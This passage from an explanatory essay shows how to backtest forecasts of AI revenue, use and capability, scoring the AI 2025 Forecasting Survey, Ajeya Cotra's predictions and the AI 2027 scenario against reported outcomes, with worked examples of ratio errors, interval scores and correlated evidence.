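A weighted average of conditional medians also doesn't always match the overall median. Weighting the three conditional medians for work hours in 2030 by the economists' average probabilities gives 12.6%, compared with their overall median of 10.1%. This can happen even if every economist answered consistently, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. A forecaster with access to the individual answers should therefore calculate each person's overall forecast first, then combine those forecasts.

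## Testing forecasts against realised adoption

Several forecasts of AI revenue and use can already be compared with actual results. This comparison, called a backtest, shows how large the error was and, if the forecaster recorded enough detail, what caused it. The cause matters because an outdated starting figure is easier to correct than a mistaken view of how people adopt AI.

### How to score a forecast

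A backtest takes six steps:

1. Save the original forecast, with its date, exact wording, starting figures and range.
2. Choose the definition and source of the outcome before anyone knows what it will be.
3. If the quantity grows exponentially, divide the outcome by the forecast instead of subtracting one from the other.
4. Work out how early or late the forecast was.
5. Put the real values of the inputs into the forecaster's model one at a time, to see which of them caused the error.
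6. Compare the forecast with a simple trend that the forecaster could have drawn at the time.

Definitions need care because companies change while a forecast is running. AI Digest (2025) asked forecasters about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Then xAI acquired the social network X, so AI Digest decided to count only an estimate of xAI's AI-related revenue. Otherwise X's sales would have looked like growth in AI.

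When error is measured as a ratio, forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor count as equally wrong. If the outcome is $20 billion, forecasts of $10 billion and $40 billion are both off by a factor of two, although the second is twice as far off in dollars. Percentages that cannot exceed 100%, such as the share of firms using AI, are better compared in percentage points or log-odds.

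The timing error follows from the ratio:

timing error in years = ln(outcome ÷ forecast) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

A forecast that is off by a factor of two is half a year early or late if the quantity grows fourfold a year, but almost four years early or late if it grows by 20% a year.

The fifth step works only if the forecaster wrote down the inputs. Suppose a forecaster used projections of compute, capability and price, and a price elasticity of 0.8, to predict revenue of $10 billion, and actual revenue was $26.1 billion.

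| Real value added to the model | What differed from the projection | New result | Share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $10.0 billion | |
| Compute | Companies had more chips for customers | $12.0 billion | 19% |
| Capability | Models improved more for their compute | $15.0 billion | 23% |
| Price | The price per task halved instead of staying the same | $13.1 billion | −14% |
| Adoption and usage | Whatever remains | $26.1 billion | 72% |

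Each share is the logarithm of one step's ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio, 2.61. The price share is negative because halving the price multiplies usage by 1.74 but revenue by 0.87. The last row combines adoption with any errors in the model, such as a wrong elasticity, so the forecaster should check it against adoption surveys.

### The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) summarised 421 people's answers to a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they had little reason to underestimate AI.

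Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. The table's last column divides the actual improvement by the improvement the median respondent expected. For revenue, it compares logarithms.

| Question | Starting figure in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Actual ÷ expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
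| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 152% |

Epoch AI concludes that respondents were mostly right about benchmarks but greatly underestimated revenue. The contrast seems weaker in the last column, where their forecasts were further off for the Cybench benchmark than for revenue. Both questions gave outdated starting figures. A US government institute had already measured a Cybench score of 45%, and the OpenAI revenue figure dated from August 2024.

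The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly due to luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was well below the outcome, and the median of those made afterwards was somewhat above it. A forecaster running a backtest should therefore score the two groups separately. OSWorld scores are hard to compare over time because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

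According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 performed about as well as those who expected it later.

### Why the revenue forecast was too low

Revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast. Since it grew about 4.8-fold during 2025, the median forecast was about five months behind actual revenue.

The outdated starting figure may explain part of the error. OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024, while the survey gave $4.7 billion for all three companies. If respondents took $4.7 billion as the level at the end of 2024, they expected 3.4-fold growth in 2025. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $21.8 billion, which would remove nearly half of the error on a log scale.

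However, AI Digest listed the dates of the figures. Respondents who noticed that most of the total dated from August would have expected 3.4-fold growth over 16 months, or 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying $6.4 billion by 2.5 again gives $16 billion, so in that case the starting figure explains nothing. We cannot tell from the published medians which calculation people made. Few seem to have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

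A simple trend would have done better than the median respondent. By AI Digest's figures, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a rate of 3.4-fold a year. Anthropic's rose from $100 million in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024, or 6.3-fold a year. Extending both trends to December 2025 and leaving xAI at its reported $100 million gives

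$18.4 billion + $6.3 billion + $0.1 billion = $24.8 billion

Respondents expected growth to slow, but it didn't. The outcome was 1.2 times the trend's forecast, so the trend's error on a log scale was about a third of the median respondent's.

Repeating the previous year's growth rate has also worked fairly well when applied to Anthropic alone. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists annual revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Repeating the 2024 growth rate would have predicted $3.6 billion for 2025, which was too low. Repeating the 2025 rate predicts about $55 billion for 2026. Mint reports $33 billion for the first nine months, so Anthropic would need roughly $22 billion in the fourth quarter to reach that prediction. Its October run rate of $81 billion is equivalent to about $20 billion a quarter.

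The forecasting site Metaculus asked the same revenue question, and its *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) shows an estimate of $29.8 billion, almost exactly right. But only 13 people took part, and they could revise their answers until 31 December 2025. Because the forecast was made later in the year, it is not comparable with either the survey or the trend.

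### Checking the range as well as the median

A forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. In the AI 2025 survey, only 57.7% of the 111 usable revenue intervals did. For the benchmarks, the share ranged from 70% to 87%.

This suggests overconfidence about revenue, but the 111 answers are weaker evidence than they might seem because they all concern one outcome. If revenue had reached $16 billion, far more of the same intervals would have contained it. Coverage is a better measure of calibration when one forecaster answers many unrelated questions, though chance still has a large effect. A forecaster whose 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated will still get six or fewer out of ten right about 12% of the time.

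Coverage also rewards people for giving uselessly wide ranges. The interval score prevents this by counting the width of the range as well as any miss. For an 80% interval,

score = width + 10 × distance between the outcome and the nearest end, if the outcome falls outside

Lower scores are better. For revenue, both quantities should be in logarithms. With base-10 logarithms and an outcome of $30.4 billion, three ranges would score as follows:

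| Range | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $25 billion | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| $8 billion to $40 billion | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| $1 billion to $1 trillion | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey even though she badly underestimated revenue. She had predicted about $17 billion, and the outcome by her figures was about $30.5 billion. Grading her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She notes that this is the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be.

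Her median forecast for the three companies' combined December 2026 revenue, multiplied by 12, is $110 billion. Her 20th percentile is $60 billion and her 80th is $300 billion, which implies a 60% chance that the outcome falls between them. She describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and fivefold growth would give about $152 billion. The dollar figure is safer to score than the multiple because her percentiles are also in dollars.

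By autumn 2026, press reports already implied more than her median. Anthropic's July run rate and the nearly $70 billion that Mills reported for OpenAI total $135 billion, but both figures are unconfirmed and they are two months apart. Newer figures make a better comparison possible:

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Total without xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2026 | $71 billion | about $50 billion | $121 billion |
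| Latest available | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) | $131 billion |

The Anthropic figures come from the company's own disclosures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The OpenAI figures are still unconfirmed, but two reports support them. iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave investors a figure of about $50 billion in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no change in the two months to the end of November. Both reports give further reason to doubt the $70 billion figure.

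The total passed Cotra's median at least three months early and remains well inside her range. If Anthropic keeps growing at its July to October rate and OpenAI stays flat, the two will reach about $144 billion in December, or 1.3 times her median. If growth instead repeats that of 2025, all three companies will reach a combined $145 billion.

Two details make the total less reliable as a measure of use. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, according to iXBT. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. Removing 7% of Anthropic's October run rate would lower the total by less than $6 billion, leaving it above $110 billion.

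Cotra's errors about capability have meanwhile changed direction. In August 2026, she reviewed ten predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence) and judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She warns that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

One of the ten predictions, about AI organising a child's birthday party, shows how hard it is to grade capability and use separately. Cotra found no documented case of AI doing this from start to finish. It might already be possible, but only with more setup and expense than parents would accept. She marked the prediction as unclear.

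### Compute and adoption in two scenarios

The *AI 2027* scenario made predictions about both compute and use. Its authors graded them in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026):

| Subject | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on pace |
| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably none substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February |
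| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion by June | $500 billion by October |
| Agents that act as personal assistants | They "struggle to get widespread usage" | Correct |
| Agents in companies | Many companies fit them into their work | Broadly correct |

Compute and adoption both stayed close to the scenario, so these results don't show that one was easier to predict. "Widespread usage" has no threshold, so that prediction would be hard to prove wrong. The revenue prediction is a proper test, but an easier one than the survey's, because *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, after several months of the year's growth.

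The project also measured how fast the world was moving compared with the scenario. For example, measured from publication in April, OpenAI took six months to reach a valuation that the scenario's company reached in two, which is about a third of the scenario's pace. Averaged across categories, progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, by the project's estimate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, because seven of them concern compute. In a 2026 update, the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it had also removed some older benchmark and compute predictions, so faster progress may not fully explain the increase.

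For 2026, the scenario has the leading company reaching $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October was 1.5 times the scenario's figure. Its reported target valuation for a public offering was lower than the scenario's, at about $1 trillion according to NDTV Profit and $1.4 trillion according to The Straits Times. The scenario's company is worth 45 times its revenue, while Anthropic would be worth 12 to 17 times its revenue. A forecaster who used valuation to estimate customers' use of AI would have wrongly concluded that it was below the scenario's forecast.

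In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the largest training clusters of around 2026 to have the computing power of about a million H100 chips and to need about a gigawatt of electricity. The Amazon and Anthropic site at New Carlisle comes close, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts.

His revenue projections were less accurate. OpenAI's revenue had been doubling every six months, and from that trend he projected about $10 billion a year by late 2024 or early 2025. It was $6 billion at the end of 2024 and, if it grew steadily, reached $10 billion around June 2025. In what he called a naive extrapolation of the same trend, he also projected that a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached that level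 by then, though together they were close. Google's and Microsoft's AI revenue is harder to separate from the rest of their sales.

Forecasts from the same kind of trend were therefore too high for 2024 and too low for 2025. A forecaster who responded to the first error by predicting slower growth would have underestimated 2025 by even more.

### ChatGPT's users and AI at work

ChatGPT's user base grew more slowly than OpenAI had hoped. In December 2024, the Financial Times reported that the company was aiming for a billion users within about a year. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and, by PYMNTS's figures, nearly 1.2 billion in November 2026. If growth was steady between those dates, it would have had about 870 million at the end of 2025 and reached a billion around May 2026.

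On that estimate, OpenAI missed its goal by 13% and five months. The median survey respondent's revenue forecast was also off by about five months, but this amounted to a factor of 1.9 because revenue was growing much faster. The billion was a company target, which managers may set high on purpose, so missing it is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than an error in a respondent's honest estimate.

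Murphy and colleagues included adoption only in the third wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025. The panel's forecasts of AI-assisted work hours are for 2030, so nobody can resolve them yet, but a forecaster can still check whether use is on course. The table compares the survey by Bick and colleagues with a path that grows at a constant percentage rate from 4.1% of work hours in August 2024 to each group's median forecast for mid-2030.

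| | Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Path to the panel's 18% | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Path to the economists' 10.1% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| Survey reading | 6.3% | 5.3% |

In the second quarter, use was exactly on the panel's path, and in the third it was slightly below the economists' path. Someone could support either group by reporting only one of these readings, but the survey is too noisy to favour either forecast, and actual adoption may not follow a steady path.

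### Internet traffic around 2000

An older case shows the risk of assuming that rapid growth will continue. In the late 1990s, executives at the network company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days, and the US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in 1998. Traffic had grown roughly that fast in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs found that by 1997 it was doubling only about once a year.

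Doubling every 100 days multiplies internet traffic by about 12.5 in a year and by nearly 2,000 in three years. Doubling every year multiplies it by eight in three years, so a three-year forecast based on the faster rate would be too high by a factor of about 250. At the slower rate, traffic takes 11 years to reach the forecast level, eight years later than predicted. Telecoms companies laid far more fibre than they could use, and many of them went bankrupt.

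The internet did become as important as its supporters expected, and traffic that doubles every year is still growing very fast. The mistake was to treat two exceptional years as the normal rate. The case is a warning against treating capacity as evidence of demand, because investors could see the fibre being laid more easily than the traffic it carried. It is a weaker guide to how AI growth will end, because telecoms companies had spare capacity, while in late 2026 companies that rented out AI chips had almost none.

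### Do the errors run in one direction?

The graded forecasts err in both directions. For 2025 and so far for 2026, independent forecasters have mostly underestimated revenue, and Anthropic underestimated demand when it planned its capacity. Aschenbrenner overestimated OpenAI's revenue for early 2025, and OpenAI overestimated its number of users. EconoTimes reported that by late 2026, OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

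Evidence about firms is more limited. The logistic curves fitted earlier to two Census readings were slightly too low for October 2026, but nobody published them as forecasts.

Productivity forecasts can barely be tested yet, since those of Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs each cover a decade. Even the contribution to productivity that Arnon projected for 2025 was too small to detect in national statistics.

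Epoch AI discusses Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive as quickly as optimists predict, but more useful only as quickly as sceptics predict. Revenue in 2025 grew faster than even optimistic respondents expected, which contradicts the second half of the remark. The share of work hours supports that half better. Revenue can rise steeply when a few customers, such as software companies, pay much more, even if most people's use hardly changes.

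A few years of results cannot settle whether forecasters have a general bias. The survey median and Cotra's forecast both missed the same outcome, so they count as little more than one result. The 2026 revenue figures come from the same companies and partly from the same products. If n results each have the same correlation with one another,

effective number of independent results = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

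Five revenue forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Even with unbiased forecasts and two fully independent years, revenue would exceed the median in both years a quarter of the time.

Correcting new forecasts by the size of the last error would therefore be a mistake. Multiplying Cotra's $110 billion by the survey's factor of 1.9 gives $209 billion, far above where revenue appears to be heading in December 2026. A forecaster can use the record more safely by starting from the recent trend, explaining any departure from it, and setting a range wide enough to include both a year like 2025 and a slowdown like internet traffic's after 1996.
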